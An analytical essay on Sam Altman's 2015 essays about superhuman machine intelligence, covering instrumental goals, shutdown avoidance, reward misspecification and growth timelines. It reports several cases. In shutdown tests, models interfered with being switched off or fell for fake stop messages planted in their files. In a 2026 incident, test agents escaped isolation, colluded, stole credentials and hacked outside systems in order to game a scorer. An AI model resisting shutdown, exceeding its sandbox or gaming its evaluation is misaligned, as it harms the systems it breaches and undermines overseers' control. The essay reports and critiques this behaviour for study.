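# Sam Altman's 2015 essays on the danger of machine intelligence

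## Who Altman was and what was being said about AI in early 2015

In February and March 2015 Sam Altman, an American investor in start-up companies, published two short essays on his blog about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called the development of such machines "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2* he asked the US government and all other governments to regulate their development. Later that year he co-founded a laboratory to do this work, OpenAI, which was announced on 11 December as a non-profit research company (OpenAI, 2015) and later released ChatGPT. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and another of OpenAI's founders, quoted both essays against Altman in the *Complaint* (2024) that opened a lawsuit over the company's direction.

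Altman called what he feared "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI, which most writers now call "superintelligence". He explained in a footnote that he preferred "machine" to "artificial" because "artificial" suggests something unreal or not very good.

### Altman's position

In early 2015 Altman was 29. He had studied computer science at Stanford, where he spent time in the AI lab, and had dropped out in 2005 to start Loopt, a company that let mobile phone users share their location with friends. Loopt was in the first group of companies that Y Combinator funded. It never became large, and Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) records that the payments company Green Dot bought it in 2012. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, then spent more than a year trying to recruit Altman. Graham's *Sam Altman for President* (2014) announced on 21 February 2014 that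 Altman would take over the firm. It praised his understanding of start-ups and did not mention AI. Altman held the post until 2019, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024).

Y Combinator is a start-up accelerator. Twice a year it invests a small sum in each of many very young companies, which move to Silicon Valley for a few months of advice. By its own later figures, it invested $150,000 in each of about 200 companies at a time. Whoever ran it therefore helped decide which founders got their first money, and had the attention of the larger investors who came in afterwards. The second essay reflects that position, where Altman expected regulation to work partly through financing, since most venture firms do not want to break major laws.

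Altman had published no research in AI. The only personal experience he offered in the first essay was two memories from his student days, about ten years earlier. He recalled that programs in the Stanford lab often reached their targets in ways nobody had predicted, and that his undergraduate adviser had become excited about AI again because brain research hinted at a single algorithm behind all intelligence. Readers in 2015 therefore had little reason to take his word on technical points, but his opinion still mattered because he could influence where money and people went.

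### The ideas he took over

The essays rely on a handful of concepts that philosophers and a few computer scientists had developed over the previous decades. Altman explained them only briefly.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, uses *superintelligence* to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. A chess computer does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. The definition depends only on what a system can do, not on whether it is conscious or how it is built. VentureBeat, reporting on Altman's second essay, described superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) as machines that "get smarter on their own". Self-improvement is a separate idea, since a machine could in principle exceed humans at everything without improving itself.

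An *existential risk* is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Those prospects could be destroyed even if people survived, for example under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. People who work on existential risks treat them as a separate category because humanity could not recover and try again.

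*Instrumental goals* are things an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to endow a hospital both want money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines would have instrumental goals too, because a program pursuing almost any aim will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its aim unchanged and acquires more resources. Nobody needs to program these goals in. Bostrom combined this with the claim that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily have decent aims.

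*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which an AI improves AI, and the improved version does so again. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Whether an explosion follows depends on a race between two quantities, which Bostrom wrote as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In this formula, the rate of improvement is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into making the system better, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, each gain in intelligence increases optimization power. If recalcitrance stays level, growth speeds up. If improvements become harder to find faster than the system becomes more intelligent, growth slows down. The formula doesn't specify how recalcitrance will change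 as the system improves, which is the point in dispute.

Bostrom brought all of this together in *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that most goals would turn out badly for humans if it pursued them without limit, and that people therefore need to learn how to control such a system before they build one. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic and recommended it to his readers. Much of his first essay condenses its argument.

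### What machines could do

Programs in early 2015 were far from any of this, but two results had impressed Altman. In a footnote to the second essay, he mentioned software that beat people at video games it had never seen before and software that wrote captions for photographs of complicated scenes.

The game-playing program came from DeepMind, a London company. Its researchers had shown an early version in December 2013, and they published the full account, covering 49 Atari 2600 games, in the journal *Nature* on 25 February 2015, coincidentally the day of Altman's first essay. The program received the screen's pixels and the score, and could work the controls. It began by pressing buttons at random. A neural network (a program made of many simple units whose connections change with training) learned to estimate how many points would eventually follow from each possible move. After each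 move, the program calculated a better estimate by adding the points it had just won to the network's slightly discounted estimate of the best it could do from the new screen. It then adjusted the connections to bring the original estimate closer to the better one. On 29 of the 49 games, it reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score.

Altman's description was a little generous. The software had "never seen" each game at the outset, but the researchers trained a separate network for every game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, the software scored practically nothing. The result was striking because one learning method, with the same settings, worked across dozens of different games without being told the rules.

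The captioning programs, which groups at Google, Stanford and elsewhere presented in late 2014, joined two networks. One, already trained to recognise objects, reduced a photograph to a list of numbers. The other, trained on many thousands of pictures with captions written by people, turned those numbers into a sentence, choosing each word based on the picture and the words so far. The sentences were often right and sometimes absurd. Altman said he was always surprised at how unimpressed most people seemed.

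By early 2015, Google owned DeepMind, a company whose declared aim was general intelligence. News of the purchase by Google, one of the richest firms in the world, had broken in January 2014. Musk says in his legal complaint that he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, had tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves, and had spent an hour on a call trying to talk its co-founder Demis Hassabis out of selling to Google. This is only Musk's account, but it fits the worry about Google that he and Altman soon shared.

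### Warnings and scoffing

Other well-known people had warned about AI before Altman. The *Timeline of OpenAI* records that Musk called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in January 2015 that he too was concerned about superintelligence. The trade press grouped Altman with them, somewhat disrespectfully in Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

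The headline was partly fair. Altman was late to warn about AI, and he acknowledged this at the start of his second essay, where he remarked that people had talked a lot about the dangers but not much about what to do. His list of proposals for governments was more unusual.

The warnings had not won over the technology industry either. Altman complained that many people were "almost proud" of their belief that nobody would ever reproduce in silicon what goes on in their neurons. Soon after the second essay he published *Technology predictions*, a list of confident statements about the limits of technology that had turned out wrong, among them Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in 1933. The last entry, which he credited to "many otherwise smart people, 2015", reads "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous". The list is weak as an argument, since anyone can collect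 failed denials and leave out the ones that held up. It even includes an overly optimistic forecast, that bitcoin would trade at $10,000 or more by the end of 2014. But it suggests how odd his view still sounded to the people around him.

### What Altman had written a year before

Altman had written about AI in a different tone a year earlier, in a blog post titled "AI". He published it in February 2014, the month Graham announced Altman's promotion. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do, would "be the biggest development in technology ever" if anyone made it work. He added that several companies were making progress towards it and that the good ones were "very secretive about it". Musk quotes both phrases in the complaint as evidence that Altman already shared his concerns.

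The two phrases are poor evidence for that. The first expresses excitement, and the second is the kind of remark an investor makes about a promising market. Readers who discussed the post on the forum Hacker News in 2026, in a thread copied on frontpage, picked out other passages, which concern creativity and the division of labour. The best outcome Altman could think of was that computers become very good at doing and humans very good at thinking. He did wonder whether people might not want to build conscious machines, which is the closest any of the quoted passages comes to a warning. None of them mentions extinction, loss of control or regulation.

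He was calmer still on stage that year. Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, recalls him telling a *Wall Street Journal* conference in 2014 that computers and humans are good at very different things, and that no computer system was anywhere near good at cases that call for judgment, creativity or empathy. By February 2015 he was writing that human creativity might be no more than what emerges from a few algorithms with a lot of computing power, and that the field could be "one algorithm away".

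Altman's alarm was new, or at least newly public. Bostrom's book had come out between the 2014 post and the first essay. Altman praised it, which makes it the most likely single influence, though he did not say it had changed his mind.

### When the essays appeared, and who read the drafts

The first essay appeared on Wednesday 25 February 2015, according to both the complaint and the *Timeline of OpenAI*. Reports place the second between Sunday 1 March and Friday 6 March. VentureBeat covered it on the day it came out and dated the first to "last week", while Dataconomy wrote on Friday 6 March that the second had appeared "this week". Musk's lawyers put it in "early March". Later writers often date both essays to February, probably because Altman told readers of the first that they could read the second "tomorrow".

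Altman had meant to write only the piece on regulation. He explained that showing drafts to a few people made it clear he first had to say why anyone should be afraid. At the end of the second essay, he thanked seven people for reading drafts of both, "especially" Dario Amodei, along with Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Patrick Collison, Paul Buchheit, Geoff Ralston and Matt Bush.

Some of these people were colleagues and friends from the start-up world. Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, and Ralston were partners at Y Combinator, and Ralston succeeded Altman as its president in 2019. Collison ran the payments company Stripe, whose chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, left in May 2015 and later co-founded OpenAI.

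Three others matter more to the history of AI:

- Dario Amodei, who had trained as a physicist, was a researcher at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese search company Baidu. According to the *Timeline of OpenAI* he was at the dinner in Menlo Park around July 2015 where Altman discussed starting an AI research organisation. He joined OpenAI in 2016, led its research, and left at the end of 2020 to co-found Anthropic, now one of its chief competitors, which he heads.
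- Holden Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was building up the Open Philanthropy Project, which began to make grants on AI risk later in 2015. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. He joined Anthropic in 2025.
- Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, a small non-profit that had been warning about superintelligence for more than a decade, with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn among its donors. He moved to Open Philanthropy that summer and later directed its grants on AI governance.

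Altman had no research of his own to draw on, and his thanks to seven people show that he had taken his drafts to people who worked on AI or on its risks. We can't tell from the thanks who changed what, or whether any of the seven agreed with the result. Where the essays agree with Bostrom or with Muehlhauser's institute, the agreement is not independent confirmation, because Altman had read Bostrom and consulted Muehlhauser.

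## The first essay: why a superhuman machine might end humanity

Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* as a string of short paragraphs and did not lay out his case step by step. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will very probably build SMI at some point.
2. The machine will be trying to achieve some goal and will not care much about humans either way.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with resources that humans now use, and some, such as staying in existence, are easier to achieve with no humans around.
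4. Survival and reproduction will be among the machine's goals, either because somebody gives it that goal or because survival helps with other goals.
5. Programs often reach their goals in ways that nobody predicted, so its makers can't count on seeing the danger coming.
6. A machine with reason to remove humans would be able to do it.
7. Other dangers, such as engineered viruses, are unlikely to kill everyone.

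Therefore SMI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Altman never states the sixth step, and he only hints at the second half of the fifth. The first step is a forecast, which he supports mainly with remarks about the pace of progress. The other steps concern what a superhuman machine would do, and some are much stronger than others.

### Comparing SMI with a pandemic

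Altman granted that some other threats were "more certain to happen". His example was an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. He still put SMI first, because he thought the virus unlikely to kill every human. There is no contradiction in this, since the risk of extinction is a product of two numbers:

chance of extinction = chance that the event happens × chance that it kills everyone if it does

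The figures in this table are invented, and only show how the sum works.

| | Chance that it happens | Chance that it kills everyone if it does | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| SMI | 10% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

In this example, the pandemic is five times as likely as SMI, yet SMI carries ten times the risk of extinction. That result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1 in 20 chance that SMI, once built, would wipe out humanity. If the chance were 1 in 200, the two risks would be equal, and if it were lower still, the pandemic would be the greater risk. Altman gave no figure for this chance, but he spent most of his essay in effect arguing that it is high.

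Altman didn't explain why a virus would leave survivors, but some people live in remote places, some would hide, and some would be immune. A machine that had a reason to get rid of humans could keep searching for the survivors, which a virus can't do.

The ranking also depends on counting only extinction. Suppose the pandemic in the table would usually kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people. Its expected toll is then about 400 million deaths, against 40 million from extinction by SMI, so someone who wanted to save the most lives would worry about the virus first. Extinction is the right measure for Altman's claim, which was about the continued existence of humanity, but readers who don't share his special concern with extinction could accept all his premises and set other priorities. Altman also stressed SMI because people already feared most of the other big threats, which is a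 reason for writing the essay but doesn't affect how large the danger is.

In 2023 Altman signed a statement that made a milder comparison. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, reported it as a joint warning that AI poses a "risk of extinction" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. We can infer little about Altman's own view from this change from first place to equal ranking, because many people who ranked the threats differently had to be able to sign the same statement.

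### Indifference

Altman thought that if a machine killed everyone, it would most likely do so "in an effort to accomplish some other goal", because most goals could make use of something that humans are using. It would act without malice, just as we wash our hands without any ill will towards the bacteria on them.

Omohundro had made the same argument seven years earlier. In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources, with no particular reason to care whom it hurt.

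Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave two reasons why such a machine wouldn't stop at a modest share. One is that expansion takes less effort as technology improves, until even a small benefit justifies it. The other is that a machine can nearly always find a use for more. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it has counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Each further check would slightly raise the probability that it has succeeded. Since the agent has no other goal, it has no reason to stop checking, or to stop gathering materials and computers to check with.

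That last condition matters a great deal, because an agent that placed even a little value on people staying alive would stop once the next check was worth less to it than they were. Bostrom attached other conditions too. An agent without cheap technology may gain too little from expanding, and one with powerful rivals may have no room to expand. An agent might also do best by cooperating with people for as long as it needs them, though Bostrom warned that its behaviour would take a "sinister turn" once it did better without them. This is a fair answer to the objection that computers depend on people to run the power stations, since that dependence protects us only while it lasts.

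None of these conditions appears in Altman's essay. He also left out one of Bostrom's main instrumental goals, which is to keep one's present goals unchanged. John Danaher listed it first, together with self-preservation, in a July 2014 summary of *Superintelligence* on the website of the think tank IEET. The omission weakens Altman's argument because it leaves open why the makers of a machine with the wrong goal wouldn't just correct that goal when they noticed the mistake. Omohundro and Bostrom answer that the machine has a reason to prevent the correction, because changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve the one it has now.

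Hand-washing illustrates indifference well, but it is a poor model of extinction because it removes germs only from a small surface and for a short time. Humans haven't wiped out bacteria and could not live well without those in their gut, and eradicating smallpox took a deliberate worldwide campaign. The comparison also fits only part of Altman's argument. We wash our hands because germs can make us ill, which resembles a machine removing people who might switch it off. A closer parallel for the competition over resources is a farmer who clears a forest without a thought for the animals in it. Some species have died out that way, though many others have survived in what was left. Whether anything would be left for humans depends on how many resources the machine's goals required and how many it could take.

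### Survival as a goal

Altman gave two ways a machine might come to pursue its own survival. The first is that someone will "probably try to give a program" the goal of surviving and reproducing. Omohundro and Bostrom had concentrated on machines with harmless goals, so this is closer to an addition of Altman's own. It is also his safest prediction. Programmers had been releasing self-copying computer worms since the 1980s, and in April 2023 someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT whose goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It searched the web and posted on Twitter but achieved none of its goals. Since people will try such things, the danger depends on whether they can do it with a capable machine.

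The second route is the instrumental one that Omohundro and Bostrom had described. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized it with the remark that a chess machine plays no chess when it is off. The machine therefore has a reason to avoid being turned off, even if it doesn't fear death.

A toy case shows why the reasoning doesn't depend on chess. Suppose that a machine that stays on can bring about any one of *n* outcomes, and that switching it off leads to one further outcome. Suppose also that we know nothing about its goals, so each of these outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. Then:

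chance that the machine does better by staying on = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

If two outcomes are open to a machine while it runs, the chance that it does better by staying on is two in three. With 99 outcomes, the chance is 99 in 100. The more a machine can do, the more it usually loses by stopping. But this result depends on how we set up the example. If a switched-off machine had as many possible outcomes, the odds would be even and we could predict nothing.

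Philosophers have worked out more careful versions of this argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considered agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the value of the possible results weighted by their probability. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever the goal. He also proved that no measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the claim can't be used to predict what the agent will do. The claim is most predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, like the machine Altman had in mind, because they could then get whatever they most wanted.

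Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, was less persuaded. Assuming random desires, he found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's present desires, but he did not conclude that agents would seek power by default. His analysis therefore supports the instrumental goal Altman omitted more strongly than some of those Altman included.

The phrase "survive and reproduce" treats machines too much like animals, for which death is final. Bostrom noted, as Altman did not, that software can make exact copies of itself, so a particular copy may have little reason to protect itself as long as others will carry on with the same goal.

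In 2015 nobody could test any of this on a capable system. Researchers now can, and several have tested whether AI models accept being shut down. In tests that Palisade Research ran in 2025, models learned partway through a task that a shutdown would stop them from finishing. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that there were more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, interfered with the shutdown mechanism, in some conditions up to 97% of the time, even though the instructions forbade it.

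More recent models do much better when they can tell who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents at work, cut them off at various points and inserted an instruction to stop. They gave these to seven models, along with a way to check that the instruction came from an authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. The rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.1%.

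When the researchers removed the means of checking, Fable 5's rate on the second set of tasks rose from zero to 23% and Qwen's to 47.5%. Some of this may be sensible caution, since anyone can type "stop". In a separate test, the researchers hid fake shutdown messages in the files the agents were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more obedient models, fell for 26 of 32.

In about a quarter of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model's stated reason for carrying on was that the task came first, and in about a fifth it was that the request was suspicious. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. But on all three sets of tasks, models failed least often when the message announced that the task itself had been cancelled. This is only a hint that the models kept going to finish their work, because the messages also differed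 in other ways.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of a very small model, rightly warns against reading a motive of self-preservation into results like these. But Altman's second route doesn't need such a motive, only machines that avoid being switched off because they have something else to do. A few of today's models behave that way in a small minority of cases, usually by just continuing their work. Nothing in the tests suggests that they would hurt anyone to stay on.

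### Programs that reach their target the wrong way

Altman called the measure that a program tries to maximise its "fitness function". He gave no examples of the unpredicted solutions he remembered from the Stanford lab, but researchers have collected many similar ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a program rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, which put a bucket over its head so that it could see none. Another program was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on how high the top of the red block was when the program let go. It turned the red block on its end and let it fall.

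Such surprises are sometimes what the programmer hoped for, as when a chess program finds a move no human had considered. They do harm when the measure omits something people care about and the program is capable enough for the omission to matter.

Altman's description was also too simple for the systems that companies build today. He wrote as though a program pursues the measure its makers gave it. In modern training the measure only shapes the program, which may end up pursuing something else that coincided with a high score. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Perfecting the measure would therefore not have been enough. Altman didn't discuss this kind of failure, but if anything it strengthens his case.

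The largest known example of a program pursuing its goal in the wrong way happened at OpenAI, the company Altman went on to lead. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. It ran them as many separate agents, which it meant to keep apart from each other and from the internet. Some of the agents got round those limits and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with each other without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said the company had had "a significant security incident", as quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

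The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR found that many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. The scorer did not check their methods, so their further effort gained them nothing. OpenAI compared the episode to a well-known game-playing program from about ten years earlier, which learned to circle and repeatedly collect the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

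This strongly supports Altman's claim about fitness functions. OpenAI did not foresee what its models would do, though it had the means and every reason to. His claim about resources also has some support. OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group, though nobody had given them that aim.

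The evidence on survival, if anything, goes against Altman's view. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to find something out for the other agents. That looks more like Bostrom's picture of interchangeable copies than Altman's struggle to survive.

The evidence on indifference is mixed. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others called it unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop private data from being copied. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that customers get. Both the company and Altman's critics can take some comfort from that figure, but it means the restraint came largely from those instructions and software.

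### Must a capable machine be single-minded?

Altman went from "most goals could use our resources" to "wipes us out" in a single sentence. Thorstad objects that this sentence combines three different claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. The first claim doesn't imply the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To reach his conclusion, Altman would have to show that machines would have no such scruples, or very weak ones.

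Thorstad thinks that modern training gives us reason to expect the opposite. In a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and it refused on obvious moral grounds. A machine given its goals as a bare formula might behave like the one in Russell's story, but one trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned that nobody wants this. Thorstad accepts that training will leave some errors in a system's goals, but thinks that no known example is nearly as large as the argument requires.

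This was a good reply to the essays of 2015, when people imagined writing a goal into a program by hand. But showing that a model understands morality doesn't show that it will act on that understanding. GPT-4o was answering a question about an imaginary case. A month after the date on Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents were working on a long task that would be scored at the end, and some of them acted against a moral judgment they had just written down.

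Training can also teach a system unwanted behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that penalising a system whenever it seeks power may teach it to do so discreetly, because seeking power often gets results and the system still earns rewards for them when nobody notices the method. OpenAI found something similar in its records of training the model behind most of the July attack. Training reinforced the model's attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and these attempts became more common.

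Training may still work. Fable 5's record on shutdown suggests that it can work very well on behaviour that developers have anticipated and can test. The dispute is about behaviour they haven't anticipated, in situations they cannot rehearse. Tarsney, who is unsure how hard the problem is, thinks the argument for danger rests on this point. If machines tend towards power by default, developers need to be confident that they have trained the tendency out before they release a very capable one, and they may get only one chance to find out whether they have succeeded.

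Defenders of the argument have also made concessions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) maintains that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid human control, but accepts that this establishes "an incentive, not a prediction". Omohundro had already qualified the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Altman left this qualification out of his first essay, although the safeguards in his second assume it.

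Thorstad shows that the first essay gives no good reason to think that SMI would *probably* kill everyone. But Altman's main claim was a ranking of threats, and in the invented table above, a 1 in 20 chance was enough to put SMI well ahead of the virus. A reader can agree with Thorstad about the likely outcome and still find it hard to put the chance below 1 in 20.

### Could the machine win?

A machine that wants resources or has a reason to resist endangers humanity only if it can prevail. In the essay, Altman gives no argument that it could, beyond the word "superhuman". He conceded that machines were probably still far from building killer robots without human help.

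An ordinary chess program can't stop someone from unplugging it, because it only searches through legal moves, but an agent that can write and run any code it likes can do almost anything that can be done with a computer. The agents of July 2026, for example, were told to work on a test and got into other companies' machines. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project on responsible intelligent systems at Utrecht University, makes an old objection when it dismisses Omohundro's dangerous chess computer as a misunderstanding. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, but it fails for agents that can write and run their own code.

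That is still a long way from defeating humanity. Holden Karnofsky, who had read Altman's drafts, tries to fill the gap in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He argues that AI systems would not need to be much smarter than people if enough of them worked together, since software is easy to copy. The July incident gives his argument some support, because METR found that the agents achieved things as a group that none could have managed alone. But they also got in one another's way, attracted attention and lost their access when OpenAI's staff stepped in. Altman needed an argument about power at this point in the essay, but he turned to evolution and the Fermi paradox instead.

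### Evolution

Altman wrote that evolution "will continue forward" and that humans may disappear if they are no longer "the most-fit species". He thought this would be "the system working as designed".

In biology, fitness means how well an organism leaves descendants in its particular environment, so no species is the fittest overall. Bacteria, ants and humans all do well at once, and the arrival of humans did not wipe out simpler creatures in general. Humans did drive some species extinct, mostly by taking their habitat, but that is an example of the indifference argument, not a separate argument from evolution. Natural selection also needs a population that copies itself, with variations that affect how many copies survive. Machines might come to meet that description, but so far companies decide which models to copy, and they copy the ones that customers find useful.

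Altman's remark that survival and reproduction "worked well for biological life" has a similar weakness. Bostrom warned against this comparison. He wrote that even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it had evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. If machines avoid being switched off, the reason has to come from their goals and their training. Omohundro compared machines with evolved creatures to make a different point. He said that competition removes only the irrational habits that some rival is currently exploiting, while a machine that can rewrite itself could look for all its weaknesses in advance.

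Altman then wrote, oddly, that as "a human programmed to survive and reproduce" he felt we should fight. This explains why people would resist but doesn't justify it, and by the same reasoning a machine whose goal was survival would be equally right to fight back. There are much better reasons to want humanity to continue, starting with the value people place on their own lives and their children's. The description of humans is also inaccurate. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet many people use contraception and are happy to have no children. They want things that once went along with reproduction, such as sex and company, much as the agent in the game pursued keys. Altman didn't follow up his example, which is the best natural case of a process that optimises for one thing and produces minds that want another.

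### The Fermi paradox

Our galaxy is very old and has billions of planets, so one might expect some sign of other civilisations, but nobody has found any. The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked where everybody was. One of Altman's "top 4 favorite explanations" for this is that biological intelligence always ends up creating machine intelligence, which wipes it out "and then for some reason" makes itself undetectable.

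Altman doesn't explain the "for some reason". Machines that replaced their makers would still exist, so we would have to explain why we can't see them either. His own premises suggest that we should. If more resources help with most goals, such a machine has reason to collect them from other planets and stars. Bostrom drew this conclusion in 2012. He expected a superintelligence without rivals to send self-copying probes in all directions, so that what it built would fill a sphere around its home planet, growing at some fraction of the speed of light.

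Bostrom remarks that a superintelligence unsure whether powerful rivals exist faces strategic questions we don't yet understand. One could use this to defend the explanation, since keeping quiet might be the safest choice. But every superintelligence would have to make that choice and keep to it for millions of years, because even a single exception might be visible to us.

The silence is, if anything, slight evidence against part of Altman's picture. If civilisations were common and regularly gave rise to expanding machines, we should see signs of them. Perhaps civilisations like ours are extremely rare, in which case the silence is not evidence of how dangerous SMI would be to us. Altman presented his explanation of the silence as a favourite idea rather than as proof, and his argument is better without it.

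## How soon: the essays' reasoning about time, and how it has held up

These dangers arise only if somebody builds SMI, and Altman said little definite about when that would happen. In the second essay he wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away". In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or be so gradual that people would barely notice.

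These remarks are consistent if "decades" was Altman's best guess and ten to a hundred years was the range around it. They are also very hard to prove wrong, and they contradict almost no one except people who were sure that SMI would never come or was very far off. Altman accused those people of "sloppy, dangerous thinking", but to answer them he only had to show that nobody could rule out an early arrival.

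Altman began with a comparison over 40 years. People once had Pong, he wrote, and now they had virtual reality that was hard to tell from the real thing and computers that could beat humans at most games. Both examples were generous. No headset of early 2015 would have fooled anyone for long, and the best Go programs still lost to professionals, though DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol a year later. Altman also conceded that the same 40 years had brought little progress on learning and creativity, which he thought were the really hard parts. That weakens the comparison a good deal, because the trend he was extending was mostly progress in other areas.

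### The double exponential

Altman then claimed that machine intelligence progresses as "a double exponential function". He reasoned that human-written programs and computing power were both improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would also improve exponentially.

Two exponentials multiplied together make only a faster exponential. Suppose that programs and hardware each become twice as good every two years. After *t* years the combined improvement is

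2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) = 2^t

so the product doubles every year and grows about a thousandfold in ten years. In a true double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^(t/2)).

| Year | Two exponentials multiplied, 2^t | Double exponential, 2^(2^(t/2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 4.3 billion |

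Measurements taken in years two and four would be the same for both the exponential and the double exponential, but by year ten the double exponential is four million times higher. Altman's picture of progress that looks ordinary and then shoots up is therefore a fair description of a double exponential but a poor one of a single exponential, which has the same shape everywhere. From any point on a single exponential, the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind, which is how Altman described progress ten years later in *The Gentle Singularity*.

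Self-improvement could produce the second curve, but only under a demanding condition. Under Bostrom's ratio, if a system's contribution to research grows in step with its capability, and each improvement takes the same effort as the last, capability grows by a constant percentage each year, which is still a single exponential. For the double exponential in the table, that percentage has to keep rising, in proportion to the logarithm of capability, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Research effort must keep growing relative to the difficulty of finding improvements. Altman gave no reason to expect this, and wrote as if the curve followed from self-improvement alone.

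Since then METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has begun measuring the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, based on the time a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, task length doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, just under every four months from o1 to GPT-5, and every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

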